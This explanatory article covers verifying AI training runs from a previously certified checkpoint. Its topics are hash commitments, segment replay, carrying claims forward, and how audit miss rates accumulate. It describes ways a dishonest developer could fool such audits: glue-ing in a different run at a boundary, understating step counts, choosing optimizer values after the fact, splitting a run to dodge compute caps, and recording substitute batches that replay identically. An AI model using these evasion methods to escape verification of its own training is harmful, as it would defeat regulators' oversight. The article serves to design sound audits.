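# Auditing AI training runs from a verified checkpoint

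## What is recorded and checked in a training run

Training a large neural network takes weeks or months of computation. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) starts from the problem that the trained weights alone generally don't support reliable statements about what happened during training. An audit therefore uses a record of the run, kept by the developer, the party that trains the model. The developer also makes claims about the run, for instance that the training data contained nothing from a banned source, or that the run stayed under a limit on computation. The auditor checks those claims against the record and against new computation. Papers in this field usually call the developer the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier".

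A model may go through several audits. Developers save checkpoints at intervals, stop, and later resume training. An auditor who accepted the model at one checkpoint has reason to check only the training done since. Whether this is sound depends on what the developer saved, what the earlier audit covered, and how the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

### Training as a repeated update

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch (a small group of training examples), measures the network's average error on it, called the loss, and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. It then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*,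 write this rule, stochastic gradient descent, in the form

W(i) = W(i−1) − η · ∇L(i−1)

where W(i) stands for the weights after step i, ∇L(i−1) for the gradient of the batch loss at the previous weights, and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the step.

Real training procedures carry more than weights from one step to the next, so an audit needs a more general form:

S(t+1) = F(S(t), B(t), c)

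Here S(t) is the training state after t steps, B(t) is the next batch, c is the collection of settings, and F is the update procedure that the code implements. Berghoff similarly describes training as one function applied repeatedly, and notes that the starting weights and the list of batches then completely determine the final weights. A training run is in this sense a very long calculation that anyone with the inputs can repeat.

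Training on actual hardware is not perfectly deterministic. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* that the same starting weights and batch order can lead to vastly different final weights on different graphics processors. Comparing a repeated calculation with the record therefore takes some care, unless the computation is bitwise reproducible, meaning that it gives exactly the same bits every time.

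The training state is everything the next step depends on except the batch and the settings. For most runs, it has five parts.

| Part of the training state | What it is | Effect on a repeat that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The adjustable numbers of the network | There is no starting point |
| Optimizer values | Running sums or averages of past gradients | The first steps have the wrong size and direction |
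| Step count | The number of updates so far | A learning rate that follows a schedule takes the wrong value |
| Random-number state | The current position of the pseudo-random generator | Random operations inside the network come out differently |
| Position in the data | Which examples the run has already used | The repeat trains on the wrong batches |

The optimizer values need a worked example, because the files that people pass around as "the model" commonly hold weights and nothing else. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a second number v for every weight w, a decaying sum of past gradients. If g is the current gradient, the rule is

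v(t+1) = μ · v(t) + g(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · v(t+1)

Suppose μ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, and two runs of a one-weight network have both reached w = 2. Both then train on the same batch. The gradient depends only on the weight and the batch, so it is the same in both runs, say 1. In the first run v was 0, so it becomes 1 and the weight moves to 1.9. In the second run v was 5, so it becomes 5.5 and the weight moves to 1.45. The runs began this step with the same weight, batch and settings, but they ended it with different weights because their values of v differed.

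If the record omits v, an auditor who repeats the step with v reset to zero gets 1.9 and may accuse an honest developer whose record has 1.45. A dishonest developer could also choose v after the fact to account for any endpoint of that step. For example, v = 10 takes the weight from 2 to 1. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two such running values for each weight, so its full training state holds about three numbers for every one in a weights-only file.

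### The record and how a developer fixes it

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, although some authors use the word for a copy of the weights alone. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints. If a developer trains for 10,000 steps and saves every 100, the run has 100 segments and 101 checkpoints, counting the one before the first step. In Berghoff's scheme, a checkpoint contains the step count, the weights and an open field for whatever else the next step needs, such as the random-number state. Momentum values would have to go into this field. Berghoff lets checkpoint spacing depend on the developer's circumstances, since wide spacing means more computation to repeat each segment and narrow spacing takes more storage.

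The transcript is the developer's whole record of the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) defines it as the settings (including the random seed), the sequence of training data, and the information produced during the run, such as intermediate weights. For the run of 10,000 steps, the transcript would contain the code, the learning-rate schedule, the seed, the batches in order, and the 101 checkpoints.

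A record is of little use to an auditor if the developer can rewrite it before the audit. The remedy is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, turns the three letters "abc" into 64 characters that begin ba7816bf, and a checkpoint of many gigabytes also becomes 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash.

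A developer with many files can combine their hashes into a single one. With four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the pair of hashes for A and B, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes the two results together. The last value is called the Merkle root, and the structure is a hash tree. To show later that C belongs to the set, the developer hands over C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the original. The proof grows slowly with the number of files, and for one of 1,001 checkpoints it needs at most ten extra hashes.

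The developer publishes the root in advance as a commitment, a short value that fixes the data without revealing it. If the developer publishes a root in March and the auditor asks for checkpoint C in June, only the original C will match that root. Berghoff's tree covers the settings, the batch indices and the checkpoints. The training examples stay in the developer's storage, and only their hashes enter the tree. Berghoff also requires an authenticated digital signature over the root, because an attacker could otherwise replace both the root and the record.

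### Why auditors do not rerun everything

The most direct audit is to repeat the whole training run. Berghoff divides this audit into four checks: the signature on the root is valid, the record hashes to the root, the training data hash to the values in the record, and the recorded procedure leads from the initial weights to the final model. The first three take almost no computing power compared with the fourth, which requires rerunning the entire training. Shavit likewise objects that, for the largest models, checking every transcript by rerunning it would take as much computing power as all the original runs together.

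Based on the figures in Shavit's paper, repeating the training of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, would take about 6,670 days on one H100, an Nvidia data center chip, running at its full rated speed. Repeating the training of a projected version with a trillion weights would take about 1.47 million days. An auditor with 1,000 H100s could finish the first repeat in about a week and the second in about four years. Actual chips run below their rated speed, so these times are lower bounds.

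Secrecy is a second obstacle. Repeating the whole run requires all of the training data, which developers may be unwilling to share for commercial reasons or unable to share because of data protection rules.

Both problems are smaller if the auditor checks segments of a run instead of the whole run. To repeat a segment, the auditor needs the checkpoint at its start, the data and settings for its steps, and the checkpoint at its end for comparison. Earlier steps affect the calculation only through the starting checkpoint, so the auditor can check segments in any order or on different machines, and the developer discloses only the data for the segments being checked. The run passes if every segment passes. If the auditor repeats only some segments, there is only some probability that the audit would have caught a violation.

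### From poisoned data to rules on large runs

Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed this partial verification in May 2020 as a defense against poisoning, an attack in which someone slips examples designed to manipulate the model into its training data. The auditor picks segments that the developer could not have predicted, checks that their checkpoints and batches belong to the signed tree, and recomputes them. Berghoff notes that the procedure can confirm which data the developer used, but not whether those data are harmless.

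A year later, Jia and colleagues used a similar construction for a different kind of dispute. Their "proof-of-learning" is meant to help the owner of a stolen model convince a court or other arbitrator. It is also meant for someone who outsources training to untrusted machines and wants to check that they did the work. The proof consists of the intermediate weights and the batches that lead from one set to the next. A thief who has only the final weights lacks this record, and *Proof-of-Learning* concludes that reconstructing it by running gradient descent backward takes at least as much work as training.

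That result carries over less well to audits. Proof-of-learning supplied the method of checking, but its security argument is about model theft. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as dishonest spoofing only if it takes less computation than honest training, and they assume that the forger does not have the original trainer's sources of randomness. In an audit, the suspect is the original trainer, so it has every seed and every intermediate state. A company that wants to hide a few thousand forbidden batches may also be willing to use extra computation to do so.

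Shavit moved the method into this harder setting in 2023. The auditor is a government or an international body that wants to enforce rules on large training runs, such as a cap on total computation or a ban on certain training data. The developer is a "covert adversary", a party that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. A commitment alone does not stop such a developer, which could commit to a flawless record of a different run, so Shavit ties the record to the hardware. At random moments, firmware on the chips would save the portion of the weights then in memory and store its hash where an inspector can find it. The developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that no large stock goes uncounted. Shavit presents this as a design with open problems, including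 how firmware could tell neural network training from other heavy computation.

### Who wants such audits in 2026

The demand for such audits in 2026 comes from people who want treaties and, less directly, from AI developers. The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. One option in MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026 to explain a longer 2024 report, is for data centers to log their chips' activity for later auditing and for inspectors to re-run a fraction of it on hardware both sides trust. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful actions.) The Indian Express' *How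 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for transcripts of what AI agents did. Those transcripts record behavior and are different from the training transcript defined above. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese press account, the reviewers would be OpenAI's own senior managers, each with a veto. OpenAI's proposal is therefore evidence of demand for reliable records at successive points in a run, but only weak evidence of demand for an outside party to repeat the training. Researchers see outside checks on training as work still to do. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, treats proof of which model is running as the nearer goal and lists assurance of training among future directions.

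### A run of 1,000 segments

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 equal segments and saves checkpoints 0 to 1,000. Segment 1 leads from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 1, and segment 1,000 ends at the final model. An earlier audit examined the run up to checkpoint 600 and accepted that checkpoint for a stated claim, for example, that all training up to that point used only an approved data set. Checkpoint 600 is therefore a certified checkpoint. The developer has since trained through segments 601 to 1,000 and makes the same claim about the finished model.

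If the auditor can rely on checkpoint 600, there are 400 segments left to check. Repeating all of them would take 40 percent of the original computation. Repeating 20 would take 2 percent but leave 380 unexamined. These percentages assume that the segments take equal computation, and Berghoff warns that the recorded number of steps in a segment is an unverified claim by the developer until somebody repeats that segment. A developer could list 100 steps, perform 1,000, and use the extra 900 to train on data missing from the transcript.

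Anything the earlier audit didn't check also remains unchecked at the start of the first segment after the certified checkpoint. If that audit covered only the weights at checkpoint 600, the developer can still choose the momentum values there to make segment 601 reach the required result.

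## When an auditor can accept an earlier checkpoint

The auditor who starts at checkpoint 600 newly checks only the last 400 segments but wants a conclusion about the whole run. Mathematical induction connects the two. If a statement holds at one point in a sequence and every later step preserves it, it holds at every later point.

Write P(k) for "the claim is true of the run up to checkpoint k". The argument then has two premises:

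- P(600) holds.
- For every k from 601 to 1,000, if P(k−1) holds and segment k passes its check, P(k) holds.

If P(600) holds and all 400 segments pass, P(1,000) follows. Berghoff uses the same reasoning but starts from the network's initial state. An audit that starts at checkpoint 600 has to establish P(600) some other way.

One option is to assume that the earlier checkpoint is trustworthy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a client's data. The provider publishes a hash of the base model, and the client treats that model as the trusted starting checkpoint. The client can then check blocks of the later computation separately. Because the end state of each block must match the starting state of the next, these checks together cover the whole fine-tuning run. The hash commits the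 provider to a particular base model, but the audit does not cover how that model was trained.

The later segments can't supply P(600) themselves, because a provider can compute every later step correctly from a corrupted state. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) make this point in *ReplayAudit*, another design for auditing fine-tuning. In a small test of 20 steps, with a checkpoint every five, they planted a fabricated update at step 7. Their checker caught the forgery when it examined steps 8 and 10, because it replayed both from the checkpoint at step 5 and therefore replayed step 7 too. An older version that didn't require this replay accepted the forgery. A replay from the checkpoint at step 10 would never include step 7, however many later steps it covered. Likewise, a banned batch in segment 350 of the 1,000-segment run would cause no mismatch in segments 601 to 1,000.

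The auditor depends on the earlier certificate for everything before checkpoint 600. Before using it, the auditor must confirm that the later run starts from the identical training state and that the certificate covers the claim being audited now. The auditor also needs to know the earlier audit's miss rate, have reason to trust whoever carried it out, and account for every restart, branch and merged model since.

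### Matching the state at the boundary

The certificate should contain a hash of the full training state at checkpoint 600, and the auditor should find the same hash at the start of segment 601. Xia and colleagues say a snapshot of the model alone is insufficient, for the reason the momentum example illustrated. They also examined what a provider could do if a record's hash were incomplete. If the hash left out the identifier for the agreed settings, the provider could swap the base model undetected. If it left out the batch, the provider could train on data outside the committed set, and if it left out the checkpoint, the provider could forge one in the last block.

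A developer can make a weights-only certificate usable by resetting the optimizer values to zero at checkpoint 600 and declaring the reset before training continues. The certified weights and the zeros then fix both parts of the starting state, though the reset somewhat disturbs the first steps that follow. The developer can declare other deliberate changes, such as a new learning rate or data set, in the same way. The auditor records each change as an extra step between checkpoint 600 and segment 601 and checks that the developer changed nothing else.

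A dishonest developer could also switch runs at the boundary. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this a "glue-ing" attack. The developer reports checkpoints from one run up to some point, then continues with checkpoints from another run whose earlier data it never discloses. In the example, the developer could show the certified checkpoint 600 and present as checkpoint 601 a state from a run trained on banned data. Segments 602 to 1,000 would replay correctly, and only segment 601 would fail.

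It therefore makes sense for the auditor always to replay segment 601, but this isn't enough, because the developer could make the switch in any of the 400 segments. When Choi and colleagues simulated a switch between two training runs of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the distance between successive checkpoints jumped at the switch. If the auditor sees such a jump, that is a reason to replay the segment where it occurs as well.

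### Which claims carry forward

Whether induction works also depends on the claim. Choi and colleagues list several things an auditor may want to establish, including that the run used no disallowed kind of data, stayed within a limit on the amount of training, and did not start from hidden weights. Shavit adds rules on settings and benchmark scores. The table sorts these kinds of claims by what an auditor needs from the certificate for checkpoint 600.

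| Claim about the finished model | Needed from the earlier audit | Left to check |
|---|---|---|
| No batch came from source X | The same finding for segments 1 to 600 | The batches of segments 601 to 1,000 |
| Every step followed the stated procedure | The same finding, with the full training state | The steps of segments 601 to 1,000 |
| Training began from random weights | The finding for checkpoint 0 | That no other model entered later |
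| Total computation stayed under a cap | The total so far | The computation of each later segment, added to that total |
| At most 10 percent of the examples were code | The number of code examples and of all examples | The same two numbers for the later segments |
| The model trained on at least one million safety examples | The number so far | Enough later examples to make up the difference |
| The model lacks ability Y | Nothing | A test of the finished model |

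The claim "no batch came from source X" is the easiest to extend, because it is true of a run exactly when it is true of every segment. If segment 350 contains a batch from X, the claim stays false however much clean training follows.

To check a cap on computation, an auditor needs a running total. Suppose the cap equals the computation in 900 segments. The earlier audit found 600 segments' worth and the later training used 400, so each part is under the cap but the complete run exceeds it by 100. An auditor who carries forward only the finding "under the cap" will accept the run. Carrying forward the number 600 lets the auditor see the run pass the cap during segment 901.

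The later part of a run can also exceed a percentage limit that the whole run meets. If code made up 5 percent of the first 600 segments and 15 percent of the last 400, the last 400 on their own break a 10 percent limit. The whole run complies because it contains the equivalent of 30 plus 60 segments of code out of 1,000, or 9 percent. To calculate this, the auditor needs both the percentage of code and the number of segments from the earlier audit.

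Any errors in an audit carry over into the running total it produces. If nobody replayed a segment, the auditor has only the developer's word for what it adds to the total, and Berghoff's warning about false step counts applies. An independent count of chip time limits how much a developer can hide this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such "compute accounting". A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

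The induction doesn't work for claims about ability. Its second premise fails because a model can gain an ability during a correctly executed segment. A model that couldn't write working exploits for software flaws at checkpoint 600 may be able to by checkpoint 700, even though the developer followed every rule about data and settings. Shavit (2023) also thought that extrapolating from the scale of training couldn't reliably predict specific abilities. The auditor has to test the finished model, because a test result from checkpoint 600 isn't firm evidence of what the finished model can do.

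A test of the finished model doesn't require a certified history. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a cryptographic protocol in which the developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how the model performs on them without revealing its weights. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how many training steps came before. However, the auditor has to be sure of testing the right model, which Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties of evaluations between countries. The training record still helps indirectly. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer can hide a model's abilities from outside tests, and that an auditor who knows the training data can target the tests better.

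Some rules combine the two types. In one of Shavit's examples, a model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code generation would not be allowed to exceed a set score on a benchmark. The auditor would carry forward the amount of that training and measure the score again.

### When a new rule concerns old data

Suppose the earlier auditor certified that all training up to checkpoint 600 used only an approved data set. A year later, a regulator removes source Z from the approved list. The old certificate is still correct, but the auditor now has to show that no batch came from source Z, and nobody has shown that for the first 600 segments.

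The auditor's options depend on what the earlier audit left behind. If it confirmed an ordered list of the training examples, and the examples still exist, the auditor can search them for material from Z. The auditor has to read the data again but doesn't have to repeat the training. The earlier replays still support the accuracy of the list, with the same miss rate as before. Hashes of the examples are a poor substitute for the examples. An auditor with Z's original files can hash them and look for exact copies, but this misses any document that the developer shortened or reformatted, because the altered version has an unrelated hash.

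If the earlier auditor kept only a verdict, the search is impossible. Checking segments 601 to 1,000 then supports only the narrower claim that the developer has used nothing from Z since checkpoint 600. To establish more, the auditor would have to reopen the first 600 segments, and replaying all of them would take 60 percent of the run's original computation. If the developer has also deleted the data, the auditor cannot do that either.

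The search might also find that material from Z first entered in segment 350. The new claim then holds up to checkpoint 349 and fails from checkpoint 350 on. The developer could return to checkpoint 349 and train the remaining 651 segments without Z. Alternatively, the regulator could exempt training done before the rule took effect, and the auditor could certify the narrower claim. Additional training on other data might change how the finished model behaves, but the model would still have been trained on Z.

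It is therefore better for an auditor to certify the list of data and the relevant counts than just a statement of compliance. The drawback is that the developer must keep the data and let later auditors examine it. Running counts can also go out of date. For example, a count of code examples is little use under a new rule that defines code differently.

### How errors accumulate over successive audits

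So far the argument has treated each check as certain. But an auditor who replays only a sample of segments can't establish that no batch came from source X, only that a violation above a certain size would probably have been detected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient audit will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the true one in only a few data points, so they concentrate on substantial differences.

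Suppose each audit has a 95 percent chance of catching any violation that affects at least 5 percent of its segments. That threshold is 30 segments for the audit of the first 600 and 20 for the audit of the last 400, so as many as 29 violating segments may escape the first audit and 19 the second. The final model may then have 48 violating segments in its history even though both audits passed.

As a share of the run, this is no worse than before. A single audit of all 1,000 segments with the same 5 percent threshold could miss 49 violating segments. The difficulty arises when the claim limits the number of violating segments instead of their share. If the regulator tolerates fewer than 30 in the whole history of a model, the earlier audit may already have missed 29, so the later one has to rule out even one more. To catch a single bad segment among 400 with 95 percent probability, the auditor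 must replay 380 of them. If the developer plans many rounds of training, the auditors need to divide the allowed number among the rounds from the start.

A limit on the number of violating segments also does not limit the amount of banned data. A developer that switches runs in one segment can bring in a model with any training history, and the switch adds only one violating segment.

The probability of a miss doesn't add up across audits as the number of missed segments does. If the combined finding (fewer than 30 in the first part and fewer than 20 in the second) is false, at least one part contains a violation at or above its threshold. The audit of that part accepts it at most 5 percent of the time, so the developer passes both audits at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any number of audits if the developer can't predict the samples. If the audits differ in quality, the combined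 finding has the miss rate of the weakest. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 1 percent of 1,000 blocks gives about a 65 percent chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100 of them. A certificate from such an audit carries about a 35 percent miss rate for a violation of that size, and a stricter audit of later training can't reduce it. A "passed" certificate is therefore of little use unless it also gives the size of violation the audit was designed to catch and the probability of missing it.

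False alarms do accumulate across audits. If each audit wrongly rejects an honest run 1 percent of the time, about 18 percent of honest developers would face at least one rejection over 20 independent audits (1 − 0.99^20). Keeping that total at 1 percent would require a false alarm rate of about 0.05 percent per audit. A rejection also leaves the next auditor without a certified checkpoint to start from.

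Auditors can lower the false-alarm rate by checking again after a mismatch. Choi and colleagues suggest retraining a suspicious segment several times to see whether the recorded result lies outside the normal variation between repeats. If two checks each had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, both would fail once in 10,000 cases. Independence is doubtful if both checks use the same hardware, because a difference between the auditor's chips and the developer's would affect both in the same way. Bitwise reproducible training removes this normal variation. Xia and colleagues audited an honest run 29 times for their cost comparison, and every audit passed.

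### Restarts, branches and merged models

The example has treated the run as one line from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 1,000, but actual development often has side branches. Suppose the developer trains from checkpoint 600 to 700, finds that the loss has become unstable, returns to checkpoint 650 and continues from there with different batches. The finished model still has 1,000 segments in its ancestry, and the 50 abandoned ones had no effect on its weights. A banned batch in an abandoned segment therefore doesn't contradict the claim that the finished model never trained on such data. The abandoned segments did use computation, though, so a rule that caps computation must specify whether it covers all 1,050 segments or only the 1,000 in the finished model's ancestry.

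Shavit also describes a developer reporting one long run as a series of shorter ones, each "initialized" where the last ended. With a cap of 900 segments, a developer could report a 1,000-segment run as separate runs of 600 and 400, and both would appear to comply. To prevent this, Shavit would require every new run to take its initial weights from a known pseudorandom generator and a short seed, which an auditor can use to recompute them. Training that starts from checkpoint 600 then can't pass as a new run, and its segment count starts at 600.

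Developers sometimes average the weights of two models to obtain a third. If two branches of 400 segments each start from checkpoint 600 and the developer averages their final weights, the merged model depends on 1,400 segments, with the shared 600 counted once. The claim "No batch came from source X" holds for the merged model only if it holds for both branches. The averaging takes little compute to repeat. Induction still works when a model has several parents, but the auditor needs a certificate or a complete audit for every parent. If the origin of even one parent is unknown, claims about the merged model's data are unsupported.

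The weights may give an auditor only limited evidence of an undisclosed parent. *Training Leaves Traces*, a 2026 study of how to test whether one language model descends from another, notes that similarity between two models doesn't by itself prove that one inherited the other's weights. Independently trained models share the pattern that the study's test builds on, so the test has to separate out the part specific to a particular checkpoint. A match could still justify questions to the developer. The absence of a match is weaker evidence, because auditors can compare the model only with candidate parents they already have.

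### Relying on another auditor's work

The remaining condition is that the party that issued the certificate must be trustworthy. If that earlier auditor was careless or compromised, P(600) is only an assumption. Xia and colleagues exclude collusion between provider and auditor from the attacks they consider, which is reasonable for a technical design, but an auditor who inherits checkpoint 600 can't simply do the same.

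Accountants have rules for this situation. A company's accounts for one year begin with the closing balances of the year before, so a new audit firm has to decide how far to rely on its predecessor. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 510 (Revised May 2026)* (IAASA, 2026), the Irish audit regulator's version of the international standard on these "opening balances", requires the new auditor to determine whether the closing balances were correctly brought forward and whether they reflect appropriate accounting policies. The auditor must also obtain evidence about the balances themselves by reviewing the predecessor's working papers, drawing on the current year's audit, or carrying out specific procedures. The first two requirements correspond closely to matching the training state and checking that the old certificate covers the present claim.

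A new auditor needs more than the predecessor's signature to accept an earlier checkpoint. According to IAASA, the value of the predecessor's working papers depends on the predecessor's competence and independence. For a training audit, the equivalent papers would include the list of replayed segments, how the predecessor chose them, the results, and any mismatches the predecessor explained away. The new auditor could repeat a few of those replays to test the predecessor's work, or replay other early segments to gather new evidence about the developer.

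Some developers make such rechecking easy. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers released the complete training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and software that lets anyone repeat any step on ordinary hardware. A second auditor of that model has little need to trust the first. To achieve this openness and exact reproducibility, the developers accepted central matrix calculations that ran several times slower than in a standard setup, and they trained on far less data than a comparable model had used.

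Access to the previous auditor's working papers varies in accounting too. An Irish rule cited in IAASA's text obliges the outgoing auditor to give the incoming one all relevant information. In India, professional conduct rules prohibit predecessors from sharing their working papers, according to *Significance of Auditing Opening Balances SA 510*, an article on the Indian standard. The new auditor there has to reconstruct the opening position from the client's records and signed accounts. Standard 510 doesn't apply when an audit firm only replaces the partner in charge, because the rest of the team remains, according to *Basis for Conclusions ISA 510 (Redrafted)*, in which the IAASB, the international standard-setter, explains its decisions. Similarly, an auditor who returns to a training run with the original team and files is in a better position than a newcomer.

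Auditing the current period can also provide evidence about earlier periods, though how much depends on the item. IAASA notes that if customers pay old invoices during the year, the payments are some evidence that the debts recorded at the start of the year were real. A count of goods at the end of the year gives little evidence of what was in the warehouse at the start. Replaying segments 601 to 1,000 is like the count of goods, because a correct replay is compatible with any history before checkpoint 600.

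If the evidence about opening balances remains insufficient, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Where the law permits, IAASA's standard also allows the auditor to give an unqualified opinion on the company's financial position at the end of the year and a qualified opinion on the year's results, which depend on the opening balances. An auditor of a training run could similarly report without reservation on tests of the finished model and on segments 601 to 1,000, while giving no opinion on the data used before checkpoint 600.

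## Committing to the run before it is checked

Once the auditor has accepted checkpoint 600, everything else depends on the developer's record of segments 601 to 1,000. A developer that writes this record after training can choose a history that suits the finished model. Publishing commitments in stages takes away much of that choice.

### What the developer publishes and when

Before training starts, the developer commits to what it is about to do. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal for a system that nobody has built yet, combine three items in one value:

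commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(W(0)) )

H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, root is a Merkle root, and W(0) denotes the initial weights. The specification lists the network's layers, the optimizer, the number format, the random seeds and how the developer divides the work among machines. Only its hash enters the formula, so the developer can keep the model's design secret.

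A developer that resumes at checkpoint 600 would have to replace the last item, the initial weights, with the hash of the training state from the certificate. It should also hash its code and record the versions of its software libraries, because a different version may add the same numbers in a different order and produce slightly different weights.

The developer then adds to the record as training proceeds. Xia and colleagues use a schedule for fine-tuning that, adapted to the example, looks roughly like this:

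| Moment | What the developer commits to | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Before segment 601 | Code, settings, data set, state at checkpoint 600 | Change the plan to fit the results |
| After each segment | The batches, the new training state, the reported loss | Revise a segment after seeing later ones |
| After segment 1,000 | The final weights, the number of segments, one root over all records | Repair the record after learning which segments the auditor will replay |

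The auditor acknowledges the last commitment and only then draws the segments to replay.

If the developer publishes the roots on a public ledger, everyone sees the same ones, so the developer can't give two auditors different versions. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking training done by an outside provider, takes this approach and keeps the checkpoints, optimizer values and training data in private storage.

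A published hash also shows that the file existed by the publication date. If the hash of checkpoint 742 appeared on 3 May, the developer had that file by then, though it may have computed it months earlier. If the developer publishes all the hashes at the end of the run, after segment 1,000, they show only that the record existed by that day.

### Chaining the segments and opening one item

The developer can reduce each segment to a single value and link the values in order. Let m(k) be the Merkle root of everything recorded for segment k. The chain is then

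h(k) = H( h(k−1) ‖ m(k) )

and it starts from h(600), the commitment that the developer published before training resumed. If the developer later changes a batch in segment 650, m(650) changes, and so does every link from h(650) to h(1,000). Anyone who saved one of those links will notice.

Suppose each segment has 100 batches, and the auditor asks in August for batch 37 of segment 742. The tree for that segment holds the 100 batches, the settings, and the training states at the start and end, which makes 103 items. The developer hands over the batch and at most seven hashes from the tree. The auditor uses them to compute m(742), joins it to h(741), hashes the pair, and compares the result with the h(742) that the developer published in May. The auditor doesn't have to see any other batch.

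If the developer had published only the final link, h(1,000), the auditor would also need the 258 values from m(743) to m(1,000) to work forward to it. Xia and colleagues therefore publish a Merkle root over all the records as well as the last link of the chain, which fixes the records' order. With 400 segments, a proof from that root needs at most nine hashes.

*OVIG* includes each item's position in its hash, so the developer can't pass off batch 38 as batch 37. Xia and colleagues mix a fresh random number into each record before hashing it. Without that number, an outsider who saw the hash of a short record, such as a list of settings, could hash likely settings until one matched.

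### What the developer has to store

Nobody can recover a checkpoint from its hash, so the developer has to keep the files too. At 16-bit precision, or two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, takes about 810 GB, and 100 checkpoints take 81 TB. Those figures come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues and cover only the weights. The Adam optimizer also keeps two running values for each weight, usually at four bytes each, which adds 3.24 TB per checkpoint. Many developers also keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights during training, which adds 1.62 TB.

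| What each checkpoint contains | One checkpoint | 100 checkpoints | Checkpoints 600 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 0.81 TB | 81 TB | 325 TB |
| The same, with Adam's values | 4.05 TB | 405 TB | 1,624 TB |
| The same, with a 32-bit copy of the weights | 5.67 TB | 567 TB | 2,274 TB |
| A SHA-256 hash alone | 32 bytes | 3.2 kB | 12.8 kB |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 TB costs about $50,000 a year. At that rate, the 1,624 TB in the second row would cost about $1 million a year, or 1 percent of the $100 million training budget they assume. A developer can afford this, but the cost is a reason to delete files.

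Their own design keeps only the weights from recent steps and overwrites the older ones. To answer a question about an older step, the developer has to recompute the steps from a permanent checkpoint. It can do this only if it also kept the rest of the training state and a description of how the chips performed the arithmetic. If the training is bitwise reproducible, a match with the old hash will then confirm that the recomputed checkpoint is an exact copy of the deleted one.

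*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs behind scientific results, saves space in another way. The developer publishes one Merkle root for each epoch (one pass through the training data), then learns which of that epoch's segments the auditor wants, keeps those, and deletes the rest. The disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already chosen. This would save little space for a language model trained on most of its data only once, unless the developer published roots more often. Deletion also limits later audits. If a regulator bans source Z a year later, the next auditor will find only the segments that the previous one chose.

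Recording the work inside each training step would take far more space. Jin and colleagues note that saving the intermediate results of every layer at every step requires storage proportional to the number of layers times the number of steps. They group layers and steps into blocks and save only what passes from one block to the next, since an auditor can recompute the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hash the intermediate results without storing them. For the 405-billion-weight model, these results total about 35 GB per step. They expect the hashing to slow training by 0.5 to 1.5 percent but haven't measured it at that scale.

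### What a matching hash establishes

Suppose the developer publishes the hash of checkpoint 742 in May and hands over the file in August. If the file's hash matches the published one, the auditor knows that the file has not changed since May. The match doesn't show that the file came from the claimed training, because the developer could have filled it with random numbers in May and the hashes would still match.

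The same applies to everything else in the record. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues had the provider report a false figure for how far the weights moved during a step. The provider committed to the false figure like any other, and the auditor detected it only by replaying the step. Further replays, aimed at known violations, exposed false loss figures and skipped updates.

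A hash mismatch may mean that the developer altered the file, but a disk fault would also change the hash, and so would saving the same numbers in a different file format. To prevent mismatches caused by formatting, *OVIG* requires one fixed way of writing each object as bytes.

Commitments are still valuable because they force a dishonest developer to settle on its false record before it learns which segments the auditor wants to see, so it can't correct the weak points afterward.

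### Why a correct replay doesn't identify the actual history

If segment 742 replays correctly, the recorded batches lead from checkpoint 741 to checkpoint 742, but other batches might lead there too. Suppose a one-weight network has w = 2 and η = 0.1, this time without momentum. A batch of two examples with gradients 0.5 and 1.5 has an average gradient of 1, so it moves the weight to 1.9. A batch with gradients 0.8 and 1.2 does the same. If the developer trained on the first batch but recorded the second, the replay still gives 1.9 and the false record passes.

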